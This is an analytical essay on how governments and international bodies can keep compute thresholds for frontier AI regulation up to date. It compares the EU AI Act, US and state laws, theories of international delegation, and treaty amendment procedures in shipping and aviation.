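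Schuett and colleagues consider three candidates for filling in the details: the legislature, the regulator and the bodies that write voluntary technical standards. They would choose based on who has the expertise and information, whose incentives fit the purpose of the law, and how well the level above can supervise the work. A requirement that needs frequent changes should go to whoever can change it most easily, which is rarely the legislature because it usually takes longest. Standards bodies can also be slow, especially if many participants have to reach a consensus.

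For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. They recommend making the rules more specific as good practice emerges. This advice assumes that developers know more about safety measures than officials do, and that officials are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. US nuclear regulation went the other way, from detailed rules towards broader principles. Schuett and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from that, because nuclear technology began in the military and the first regulators knew more about it than industry did.

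Their approach works better for a law's duties than for its scope. A company can work out how to make a model safe, but it needs to know whether the law covers the model, and it couldn't tell from a phrase such as "advanced AI". The United Kingdom has no threshold to go out of date because its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers, but Ansari notes that this arrangement depends on companies continuing to volunteer. The EU combines a number for the scope with broad principles for the main duties.

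### The EU's threshold and the power to change it

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under *Article 51*, as published online by the European Commission, a model is presumed to belong in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Without changing that threshold for everyone, the Commission can also add a model below it whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

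The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which alters technical parts of an EU law without a new law. Under Article 51, it "shall" do this "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, for example after algorithmic improvements or gains in hardware efficiency. The power also covers benchmarks and indicators. This provision contradicts Reuel and Undheim, who wrote that the Act had no way to update the criterion.

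Article 97 sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from the member states, and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment before adopting the act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. To object, the Parliament needs a majority of all its members, while the Council needs a reinforced qualified majority, meaning at least 20 of the 27 states, together representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

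As with the list of US military bases, the update therefore takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, and no single government can block it. The Commission's power to make updates lasts five years at a time, and either Parliament or the Council can revoke it sooner. If efficiency triples each year, the limit drifts by a factor of 1.3 during the objection period alone, or 1.7 if the period is extended. That drift is tolerable if the Commission starts each update promptly.

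The European Commission has been slow to update its threshold for "systemic" AI models. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the threshold already looked outdated and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) found that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The consolidated text of the AI Act dated 27 July 2026, a few days before enforcement began, still set the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations.

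Most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted it higher to lighten the burden on local companies, and Ansari cites research recommending 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with periodic reviews. The Act's wording supports them, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and Grok 4's training run was fifty times the threshold. But a regulator concerned with what a model can do would hesitate to raise it. If training efficiency triples each year, a model trained on 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in December 2026 would match one that needed 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the Act. If a model of that ability was worrying in 2023, it would still be worrying in 2026, even though others had overtaken it.

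The law also sets no date for a review. The environmental group that forced the EPA to revise its lead limit could point to a missed five-year deadline, but the phrase "when necessary" leaves the timing largely to the Commission. The Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically, either. The Commission has made other rules under the Act without changing the threshold. In 2026 it adopted an implementing regulation, a measure that settles how officials apply a law, based on the articles about evaluating models and fining their developers.

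### Codes, standards and postponed deadlines

The duties on these developers are broad, and a code of practice supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted the code in consultation with companies, academics and civil society, and the European Commission published it in July 2025, about two months after the deadline in the Act. The code is voluntary, but according to the text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, developers that follow neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way. The Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed the code.

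The details can become more specific without another vote in Parliament. One commitment in the code covers who in a company is responsible for managing risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a European Commission report published in October, interprets that commitment and turns its main part into a detailed checklist. This is close to the move from principles to rules that Schuett and colleagues recommend, although the checklist is advisory and doesn't change the law.

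Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, require measures to reduce risk, fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and have a model withdrawn from the market. The unit that evaluates the models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Enforcing broad duties requires officials who can judge each company's safety measures, so a small staff weakens those duties more than it would weaken a simple numerical limit.

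The EU has had more trouble with its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices. The Act left much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, and companies that follow them are presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes the delay. The Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

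The EU postponed the duties because the standards were not ready. The Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July 2026. It moved the main high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original date of August 2025. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because, in her view, they only give the EU more time.

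The amending law passed in less than eight months, which is fast for full EU legislation and not much longer than the Commission might need to draft a delegated act and wait out an extended objection period. The slower procedure produced a result first because the governments and Parliament agreed they wanted a delay, and a deadline was approaching. The Commission had no deadline for the threshold and no agreement on what the threshold should be.

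### What US laws allow

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These figures were provisional, and the order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, with no vote in Congress. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reporting, but it had not finished it when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

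The order lasted less than 15 months, and Commerce never replaced the provisional numbers. Ansari argues that it still showed that governments can run a reporting system based on computation, though nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to evade the system. It also showed the weakness of a rule that rests on a president's authority alone, because a successor can remove it without Congress as easily as the president issued it.

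California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has a firmer legal basis but is slower to update. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must publish a safety framework. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes. The department can't change the compute threshold itself, because it is in the statute and only the legislature can amend it.

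A recommendation made on 1 January 2027 could lead to a new California law that autumn, which would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2028. By then the threshold would have drifted by a factor of three. The legislature can act sooner through an urgency bill, but that needs a two-thirds majority. The safety frameworks are easier to change. Each large developer must review its own at least once a year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version and its reasons. This is principle-based regulation of the kind Schuett and colleagues describe. The company can update its safety measures quickly, but it also decides much of what they contain.

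An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have given a state agency more power by requiring it to update the compute threshold by regulation every year from 2027. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Updating the threshold every year would not have addressed that objection.

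New York's RAISE Act also puts a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the statute. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to amend it along the lines of California's law. The act sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report every year. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027, about a year and a half after the legislature first passed the bill.

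| Law | Who can change the compute threshold | Time needed | Changed so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Drafting, then three to six months | Not by 27 July 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | The Secretary of Commerce | No fixed period | No; revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state department | About a year for an ordinary bill | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |
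| New York RAISE Act | The legislature | One or more sessions | Duties begin on 1 January 2027 |

Congress had not replaced Biden's reporting threshold with one of its own by the end of 2025. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to propose a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but a federal law could override one. If that law also barred states from setting their own thresholds, the power to update them would pass to Congress or to whichever agency Congress chose.

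## Why does delegating to an international body cost states more?

When Congress lets an agency set a limit, it can later change the limit or take the power back by passing a law. A government that gives the same power to an international body shares control of that body with the other members. The government may have to obey a limit it voted against, and it usually can't rewrite the body's mandate unless others agree. Governments know this before they sign, so they tend to hand over less power or attach conditions that slow the body down.

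### Delegation, pooling and sovereignty costs

Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, define delegation as any arrangement in which two or more states authorise an international body to decide or act. A state that agrees to keep its companies below a compute threshold has made a commitment, but it delegates only if it also lets an international body change the threshold. The body's decisions need not be binding, so a panel that can only give advice also has some delegated authority. A G7 summit involves hardly any delegation, because the leaders haven't authorised the group to do anything before they meet.

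This definition also covers pooling, where states decide jointly by a vote that can go against some of them. Scholars of the European Union often distinguish pooling from delegation to independent officials because the risks differ. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, uses both. Its member states can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, so a government may be outvoted. Its Technical Secretariat carries out inspections, which creates the risk that international officials will pursue their own aims. An AI agency could likewise have its members vote on each new compute threshold or let its expert staff set it.

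A state that delegates to an international body gives up some control over its own law and policy, a loss known as a sovereignty cost. Bradley and Kelley find the term slightly misleading, since making treaties is itself an exercise of sovereignty, but they treat the loss of control as a real cost. They say it grows with the body's independence and the legal force of its decisions. It is likely to be among the highest when the body can make binding rules that take effect without ratification by each state, which is the power an agency needs to keep a technical limit up to date.

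States also give up more when they delegate authority over national security, or over fields they have always regulated themselves, such as criminal law, than when they delegate authority over outer space, where no state had much to lose. Delegation is also riskier when governments want different things, because the international body is more likely to use its discretion in ways that some of them dislike. Delegating air-traffic rules carries little of this risk, since every state wants planes to avoid one another.

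The same treaty can constrain one state far more than another. Bradley and Kelley point out that the Dominican Republic and Iran may accept the same restrictions on nuclear weapons, but the Dominican Republic has neither the means nor the wish to build any. Similarly, a ban on training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would barely constrain most governments, because no company on their territory could afford one. It would immediately constrain the United States and China, and a treaty without them would not cover most frontier developers.

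Delegation can also become more burdensome after a state joins. In the late 1960s the United States let the International Court of Justice settle disputes under a treaty on consulates, which mostly covers matters such as the immunity of consular staff. Thirty years later the court began using a clause about notifying arrested foreigners to rule on American death-penalty cases. The United States withdrew from the court's jurisdiction over disputes under the treaty in 2005.

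### How governments control an international body

Political scientists describe delegation as a relationship between a principal, who grants authority and can withdraw it, and an agent, who acts on the principal's behalf. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) applies this idea to international organisations. An agent can let its principal down by doing too little work or steering policy towards its own preferences. The principal tries to prevent this by choosing the agent carefully, watching it and punishing it when it does either.

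States can constrain an agent even when its mandate is loose. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq could decide which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for particular results.

Hawkins and colleagues found that governments control international organisations in much the same ways as legislatures control agencies, and that effective controls are not inherently harder to design. *Kiewiet and McCubbins the logic of delegation*, adambrown.info's notes on a book about Congress, lists four kinds of control: the terms of the contract, the choice of agent, monitoring, and checks by other institutions. But a government acting alone can rarely use any of these on an international body.

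*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation*, a 2012 note in the Harvard Law Review, examines the controls the United States has over international organisations. The president does not appoint their staff and can't dismiss them, and Congress often pays only part of the budget (22 per cent of the UN's in 2005). Zaring (2013), in *Sovereignty Mismatch and the New Administrative Law*, adds that no court reviews international rules the way American courts review agency rules, and that international bodies consult the public only if they choose to.

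| Control | US federal agency | Typical international body |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the mandate | Congress passes a law | The founding states agree on a treaty |
| Choosing the leaders | The president nominates, the Senate confirms | Members bargain or vote |
| Dismissing them | The president, in most cases | No single government |
| Budget | Congress | Members each pay a share |
| Review of its rules | Federal courts | Usually no court |
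| Overruling it | Congress passes another law | Members vote again or amend the treaty |
| Leaving | Companies and US states can't opt out | A state can usually withdraw |

Overruling a decision is especially difficult. If a treaty body lowers a limit and raising it again takes two-thirds of the members, a little over a third of them can keep the lower limit in place. The World Trade Organization (WTO) adopted an extreme version of this rule in 1995. A ruling by its Appellate Body took effect unless every member, including the state that had won the dispute, agreed to reject it. Under the earlier trade system, a ruling took effect only if no member objected, so the losing state could block it. Guzman and Landsidle observe in *The Myth of International Delegation* (2008) that WTO members had never rejected a ruling this way.

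Congress also has difficulty reversing an agency's decisions, since it normally needs to pass a new law. But one party can win both chambers and the presidency within a few elections, whereas no election replaces all the governments that belong to an international body.

Hawkins and colleagues expect states to delegate less when their preferences diverge, or when the voting rules don't match the distribution of power. Both would be problems for an AI agency. If about 190 states had one vote each, the United States and China would have two votes between them on rules that mainly affected their own companies. The International Monetary Fund avoids this mismatch by weighting votes. Most amendments to its founding agreement need approval from three-fifths of the members, holding 85 per cent of the voting power. The United States holds more than 16 per cent, so it can block them alone.

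Powerful states also have informal influence. The Harvard note argues that an organisation has to moderate its actions to keep its members, especially the important ones. It suggests that the US executive could have more control over some international bodies than over domestic agencies to which Congress has given lasting powers. A small state would have much less influence by threatening to leave, so it loses more control when it delegates.

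### What unanimity costs

A government that fears losing a vote can insist that nothing changes without its consent. If all *n* members do this, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a proposed change, the chance that all of them accept is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. The table also shows the results for a 99 per cent chance.

| Each state's chance of accepting | 2 states | 30 states | 190 states |
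|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 21% | less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 98% | 74% | 15% |

In the worst case in the table, about 180 of the 190 states would accept the change on average, yet it would almost always fail. For the change to have an even chance of passing, each state would have to be about 99.6 per cent likely to accept it. A technical limit also needs revising more than once. If each of 30 members is 99 per cent likely to accept each revision, five yearly revisions have only about a 22 per cent chance of all passing.

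A rule change is much more likely to pass by a two-thirds vote than by unanimity. If 30 states were each 95 per cent likely to accept a change, it would fail to win two-thirds of the vote less than once in a million attempts. If each state were only 70 per cent likely to accept, the change would pass about 73 per cent of the time with a two-thirds vote, but only about twice in 100,000 attempts if unanimity were required.

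Governments follow allies and trading partners rather than deciding independently, and diplomats usually find out who would object before they propose anything. If the 30 states voted as five blocs, each 95 per cent likely to accept, a proposal would win unanimous approval 77 per cent of the time. Negotiators can also rewrite a failed proposal or compensate a state that would lose from it.

How hard it is to get every state's consent also depends on the form that consent takes. Consensus, as the WTO defines it, requires only that no member present formally objects, so a government with little interest in the subject can stay silent. Ratification is more demanding because each state has to act. However, a state that can veto a change it would otherwise accept may hold out for a concession on something else. The calculation therefore shows roughly how quickly the difficulty grows with membership,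 but it can't predict whether a particular proposal will pass.

Guzman and Landsidle explain that under unanimity, the only changes that pass are Pareto improvements, which benefit at least one state and leave none worse off once any compensation is paid. Lowering a compute threshold will rarely qualify. It might make 29 states safer but force the thirtieth to cancel a planned training run, and that state could block the change even if the others gained far more than it lost.

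Majority voting allows a group to adopt decisions that harm some of its members. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weigh this harm against the time and effort needed to reach agreement. Harmful decisions become less common as the required majority rises, and unanimity prevents them because each member can block whatever would harm it. But reaching agreement also takes more time and effort as the required majority rises, and the increase is steep near unanimity, when the last few members can hold out for a better deal. The best rule minimizes the harm and effort combined. If a bad decision could do members great harm, they will sensibly choose a rule close to unanimity and accept slow decisions.

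States might well make that choice for AI, since a badly chosen limit could damage an important industry or weaken their defences. But delay takes up negotiators' time and also leaves the existing limit further out of date.

### Have states ever delegated much?

Guzman and Landsidle concluded that real delegations of rulemaking to international organisations are rare, technical and narrow, although political arguments often assume that states have already given away a great deal. They examined the cases that worried people most, and used Bradley and Kelley's definition of delegation, the broadest they knew, so that critics couldn't accuse them of finding few examples because they had defined the term narrowly.

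The International Labour Organization's constitution can be amended by two-thirds of its members, including at least five of its ten leading industrial members. But the constitution mostly sets out procedures, and the organisation's labour conventions bind only the states that ratify them. The WTO's rules allow voting, but according to Guzman and Landsidle, no member had tried to insist on it. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can adjust certain limits for every party, but the parties had made every adjustment by consensus. Many other treaties change their technical annexes by tacit acceptance, which lets a state avoid a change by objecting in time.

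The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a harder case for Guzman and Landsidle. Under its model Additional Protocol, a majority of the agency's board can amend the lists of nuclear activities and equipment that states must declare, without states ratifying the change. Guzman and Landsidle accept that this is a real delegation. They consider it limited because it affects what states report and, they argue, leaves a national security exception in place. They treat the UN Security Council and the European Union as the two large exceptions. Both grew out of the Second World War and its aftermath, and neither started a trend toward more delegation.

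*When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos, 2008) found that almost half of all international agreements delegate something, but most often it is the settlement of disputes. Guzman and Landsidle checked Koremenos's sample of nearly 100 agreements for rulemaking and found none that let an outside body add rules to those in the treaty. Seven let the member states do so together, possibly only by unanimity. The sample therefore contained at most a little pooling of rulemaking, and no delegation of it to independent officials.

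States are cautious even with courts. By 2008, only 65 of the UN's 192 members had accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and the United Kingdom was the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. By contrast, individuals can bring cases against their own governments at the European Court of Human Rights, which received 45,500 cases from all applicants in 2005.

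This is good evidence that states seldom give international officials the kind of power a domestic agency has. It is weaker evidence about pooling, because a voting rule can affect decisions even if no vote is held. A government that expects to lose a vote may join the consensus early in return for a concession. Guzman and Landsidle also chose many of their cases because critics had complained about them, so they may have missed delegations that drew no complaints.

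Later events at the WTO support their view that governments keep control of the bodies they create. They expected politics to restrain the WTO's Appellate Body, partly through the choice of its members. The United States went further and blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few members remained to hear an appeal.

Hathaway (2008) argues in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* that critics exaggerate how much control a state loses by delegating, because they overlook consent. A state chooses to join and can usually leave, so the body controls it only for as long as it agrees. Delegation can also let a state achieve things it couldn't achieve alone. Hathaway therefore sees delegation as more often a use of sovereignty than a loss of it.

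Hathaway accepts that a state's consent doesn't resolve every concern about delegation. The politicians who approve a treaty may not be the ones who normally make law. In the United States, the House of Representatives has no vote on treaties, so a president and Senate could use an international body to obtain a policy that the House would have rejected. Later governments also inherit their predecessors' treaty obligations, even after a change of regime. In 2008, Hathaway counted 261 new constitutions adopted since 1960.

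An international body may also use its powers in ways its founders never expected. The European Court of Justice ruled that Community law overrides national law, although the founding treaty didn't contain that principle and many governments opposed it. And a weak state's consent may not be entirely free. Few countries can realistically stay outside the WTO, because membership gives them access to the markets of about 150 others.

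Hathaway's main remedy for these problems is a right to withdraw or renegotiate. But states delegate partly to make their promises credible, and an easy exit weakens that credibility. The harder it is for a state to leave, the more other states can rely on its promise, but the more control it gives up. The Harvard note discusses this tension in a footnote and treats it as a matter of degree. Hathaway also says that withdrawal need not be without consequences. The balance would be hard to strike for a limit on AI training, because if even one government with leading developers left, it could defeat the purpose for everyone else.

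If delegation costs states as little as Hathaway suggests, they should delegate more often than Guzman and Landsidle found. Guzman and Landsidle call the scarcity of delegation a mystery, given how many problems need joint decisions. A plausible explanation, based on Bradley and Kelley's account, is that costs that are small for postal services become large when security is at stake and governments disagree. Low costs in most fields are therefore a poor guide to the cost of delegation in AI, which governments value for its military and economic uses.

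### Methyl bromide in an American court

A country's courts may refuse to enforce an international decision that its government agreed to. The leading American case concerns methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide that farmers used on strawberries and tomatoes. The Montreal Protocol phased it out but let the parties jointly permit amounts for uses they considered critical. Congress added a matching exemption to the Clean Air Act, which lets the EPA allow critical uses "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol".

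In December 2004 the EPA issued a rule setting out the American exemptions. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the rule allowed more methyl bromide than the parties' decision did, and asked a federal appeals court to reject it. The D.C. Circuit (2006) first dismissed the case because it thought the group lacked standing, meaning a sufficient stake of its own, but changed its mind after both sides supplied new information. According to FindLaw's *Natural Res. Def. Council v. Environmental Prot. Agency* (2006), the court ruled against the group on 29 August 2006 because agreements that the parties make after ratification are not binding law.

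In the passage Zaring quotes, the judges reasoned that if American courts could enforce the parties' decisions as law, Congress would have either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the president's signature or the Senate's approval. The judges didn't decide whether Congress may delegate lawmaking this way. They avoided the constitutional problem by reading the Clean Air Act as not making the decisions enforceable. The United States still had a political commitment to the other parties, but nobody could use it in court to overturn the EPA's rule.

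A clearer statute would force a court to face the constitutional question. The Supreme Court had not directly addressed it when the Harvard note appeared in 2012, but the D.C. Circuit remained suspicious of such delegation. In a 2008 case about protecting whales from ships, it remarked that the Coast Guard could not lawfully hand its decisions to an outside body such as the International Maritime Organization. The court's caution in the methyl bromide case is more striking because, according to the Harvard note, the exemption needed every party's consent, so the United States had agreed to the decision that the court declined to enforce.

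The note argues that courts should judge international delegation by the same lenient standard as domestic delegation. Under that standard, the Supreme Court had not struck down a law for lacking an "intelligible principle" since 1935. Elected politicians can see the risk that international officials will act against American wishes, and they can refuse to delegate, insist on a veto or withdraw from the body. Judges have no reliable test for telling good delegations from bad, and they know less about foreign affairs than the president and Congress do.

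Some scholars would accept international delegation only if Congress stated it in especially clear words. The note doubts this would help. Such a requirement could weaken American negotiators and wreck harmless agreements, because the other countries negotiating don't follow American rules of interpretation.

This reply is most convincing for decisions the United States could veto, like the one on methyl bromide. It is less convincing for a body that could bind the country against its vote, and by the note's own account there is little evidence on how international delegations turn out. The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on the telecommunications subsidy helps only in part, because a federal commission kept the power and the outside body merely advised it. An international body that recommended limits to an American agency would fit that pattern much better than one whose limits applied directly.

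A revised international limit would therefore probably reach American companies through an American agency. Unless Congress had told the agency to copy the international figure, the agency would have to put the new limit through notice and comment. The American rule might then come a year or more after the international decision.

Zaring uses the term "sovereignty mismatch" for the conflict that arises when officials negotiate a policy abroad with few formal procedures, and then consult the public at home on something they have largely settled. He wants Congress to pass a law that sets procedures for international rulemaking. This would make the process more legitimate, but the procedures could add to the delay.

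### Limits within the European Union

Unlike most international bodies, the European Union has an elected parliament and shared courts that can cancel its decisions. Even so, those courts limit how much power its institutions may pass to specialist agencies.

The restriction goes back to the 1958 *Meroni* judgment, which concerned the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU. The Community's executive, the High Authority, had let two private-law bodies run much of a scrap-metal scheme. Meroni, an Italian steel company, successfully challenged the amount it had to pay. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers if it supervised their use, but not wide discretion to make policy, because that would move responsibility away from the institutions the treaty had chosen.

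In 2014 the Court applied this doctrine to short selling, in which investors sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back at a lower price. A 2012 EU law let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) restrict or ban the practice in an emergency. The United Kingdom, then an EU member, argued that the law gave the agency too much discretion.

The Court upheld the power because the law set precise conditions and judges could review what ESMA did. ESMA may act only if a threat to financial markets or stability has cross-border effects and national regulators have not dealt with it adequately. It must consult the EU's board for systemic financial risk, and each measure lapses after three months unless ESMA renews it. ESMA used this emergency power in March 2020, as markets fell at the start of the pandemic, to halve the threshold at which investors had to report short positions, from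 0.2 to 0.1 per cent of a company's shares. It kept renewing the measure until March 2021.

ESMA can bind investors across the EU within days, without a vote of the member states. For permanent technical standards in finance, it normally writes a draft and the Commission decides whether to adopt it. Governments can tolerate the faster power more easily because it is temporary and a common court can stop its misuse. A worldwide AI agency would have no such court unless states created one.

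## How do existing treaties update their rules?

Most treaties have no common court or parliament to supervise a body that changes rules quickly, so how fast their rules change depends mainly on what the drafters wrote about amendments. If they wrote nothing, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies a slow default procedure.

### The default under the Vienna Convention

The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, describes the default rules for amending a treaty. A state that proposes an amendment must notify all the other parties, and each may help negotiate it. Unless the amendment provides otherwise, it takes effect once every state that negotiated it has consented to be bound, usually by ratifying it. If a party doesn't accept the amendment, the old text still governs its dealings with the others.

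An amendment that binds only the states that accept it can leave two versions of a treaty in force at once. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on the Rights of the Child agreed to enlarge the treaty's expert committee from ten members to eighteen. The amendment took effect in November 2002, after two-thirds of the parties had accepted it. Under the treaty's own rules it bound only those parties, so the committee would have had eighteen members for them and ten for the rest. In practice, the parties treated the amendment as binding on everyone. Parties to an AI treaty could hardly do the same with a disputed compute threshold. If some states moved to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and others stayed at 10<sup>26</sup>, a company could do its larger training runs in a country that had kept the old limit.

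Many treaties replace the default with a two-thirds rule, under which an amendment takes effect once two-thirds of the parties have ratified it. Meeting this threshold gets harder as more parties join. If a treaty enters into force with 15 ratifications and later has 90 parties, an amendment needs 60 ratifications. Some treaties also don't specify whether the two-thirds is based on the number of parties when the amendment is voted on or when ratifications are counted, which the United Nations handbook lists as a regular source of confusion.

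Courts can update a treaty a little through interpretation. They may read a general word such as "commerce" in its present-day sense if the states' original consent allows it. But judges may not revise what the states agreed, as Binder explains in *Change and the Law of Treaties*. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to let Slovakia carry out an "approximate" version of a 1977 dam treaty with Hungary, and told the two countries to negotiate. More than 25 years later they still had no agreement. Courts have even less room to reinterpret a number, since no court could read 10<sup>26</sup> as 10<sup>25</sup>.

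Drafters who expect much change often begin with a framework convention, which sets general duties and procedures and leaves specific obligations to later protocols. The 1992 climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. Both were new treaties that states had to ratify, and Kyoto did not enter into force until 2005. Between treaties, government representatives settle further details at a yearly conference of the parties. Binder points out that they generally do so without asking their parliaments, so responsibility for updating the rules moves from legislatures to governments.

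Several treaties let their parties change technical rules without waiting for each state to ratify. The five procedures below cover ships, aircraft, ozone-depleting chemicals, chemical weapons and persistent pollutants.

### Tacit acceptance in the ship-safety convention

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets standards for how merchant ships are built, equipped and run. Under its 1960 version, amendments took effect only after two-thirds of the parties accepted them. Between 1966 and 1973 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted six sets of amendments. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none received enough acceptances to take effect. Few governments had strong objections, but ratifying technical amendments was a low priority for them. In 1974 states adopted a new convention that included the changes.

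The 1974 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) uses tacit acceptance, in which a change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object before then. A government that does nothing therefore counts in favour of an amendment, where it previously counted against. Any party can propose a change to the technical annex. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) circulates the proposal at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it. All parties may vote in the committee, and adoption needs two-thirds of those present and voting. Governments then have two years to object, unless the committee sets a shorter period of at least one year. The amendment fails only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after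 the deadline for objections.

A government that objects in time isn't bound by the change, even if the change takes effect for everyone else. It can also accept the change but exempt itself for up to a year. Changes to the convention's articles or to the annex's chapter on general provisions still need explicit acceptance.

IMO says rule changes usually take effect 18 to 24 months after adoption. For example, work on a duty to report containers lost overboard began in 2021, and an IMO committee adopted the duty in May 2024. IMO's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026* records that it took effect on that date, about 19 months after adoption. States can't go much faster even in a crisis. After the attacks of September 2001, they wrote a security code for ships and ports, adopted it in December 2002 and brought it into force in July 2004, which was close to the minimum time the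 convention allows.

IMO has also chosen to slow the procedure down. It normally brings SOLAS amendments into force only once every four years, to spare shipowners and shipyards constant changes. The next date is 1 January 2028, with a cut-off for adoption 18 months earlier. An ordinary amendment that just missed the cut-off would wait five and a half years. IMO makes exceptions for urgent changes, and the rule on lost containers was one of several to take effect between the regular dates. Changes to the rules for gas-fuelled ships may be another. DNV's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 110)*, a summary by a company that certifies ships, gives July 2028 as the expected date for those changes, which the committee was due to adopt in December 2026.

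Tacit acceptance does little to shorten the technical work before adoption, which takes longest when the technology is new. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* describes a code for autonomous ships that took nearly a decade of discussions, legal work and trials at sea. The code is voluntary, and IMO plans to gather experience with it, adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring that version into force in January 2032. By then states will have worked on the subject for about fifteen years, and the tacit acceptance period will make up the last year and a half.

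### Aviation standards and filed differences

The 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation has 19 annexes, which cover subjects from pilots' licences to aircraft noise. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, keeps them up to date. According to ICAO, the annexes and a set of related procedures contain more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices.

States, ICAO's own technical panels and industry bodies can all suggest a change to a standard. A commission of aviation experts reviews it and asks governments for comments. ICAO's Council, made up of 36 of the 193 member states, can then adopt it by a two-thirds vote. The other 157 states have no vote but can register disapproval afterwards. The change fails only if more than half of all members do so. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that this has not happened in over 70 years.

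The Council usually adopts changes in March, typically after about two years of preparation. The period for disapproval runs until about July, and the new standard normally applies from November, eight months after adoption. For example, the *Report on ICAO Council 210th session* describes an amendment on pilots' licences that came before the Council in early 2017. Some states had agreed to recognise each other's licences automatically, and the amendment brought this practice within the rules. The expert commission proposed that the amendment become effective in July 2017 and apply from 9 November.

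A state that can't or won't follow a standard files a "difference", a notice of how its own rules depart from ICAO's, at least a month before the standard applies. It doesn't need permission or have to give a reason, so the standards are much less binding than the Council's voting rule suggests. But most governments would rather comply, because airlines from a country with laxer rules may have trouble flying abroad. Other countries have to recognise a state's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if these meet ICAO's minimum standards.

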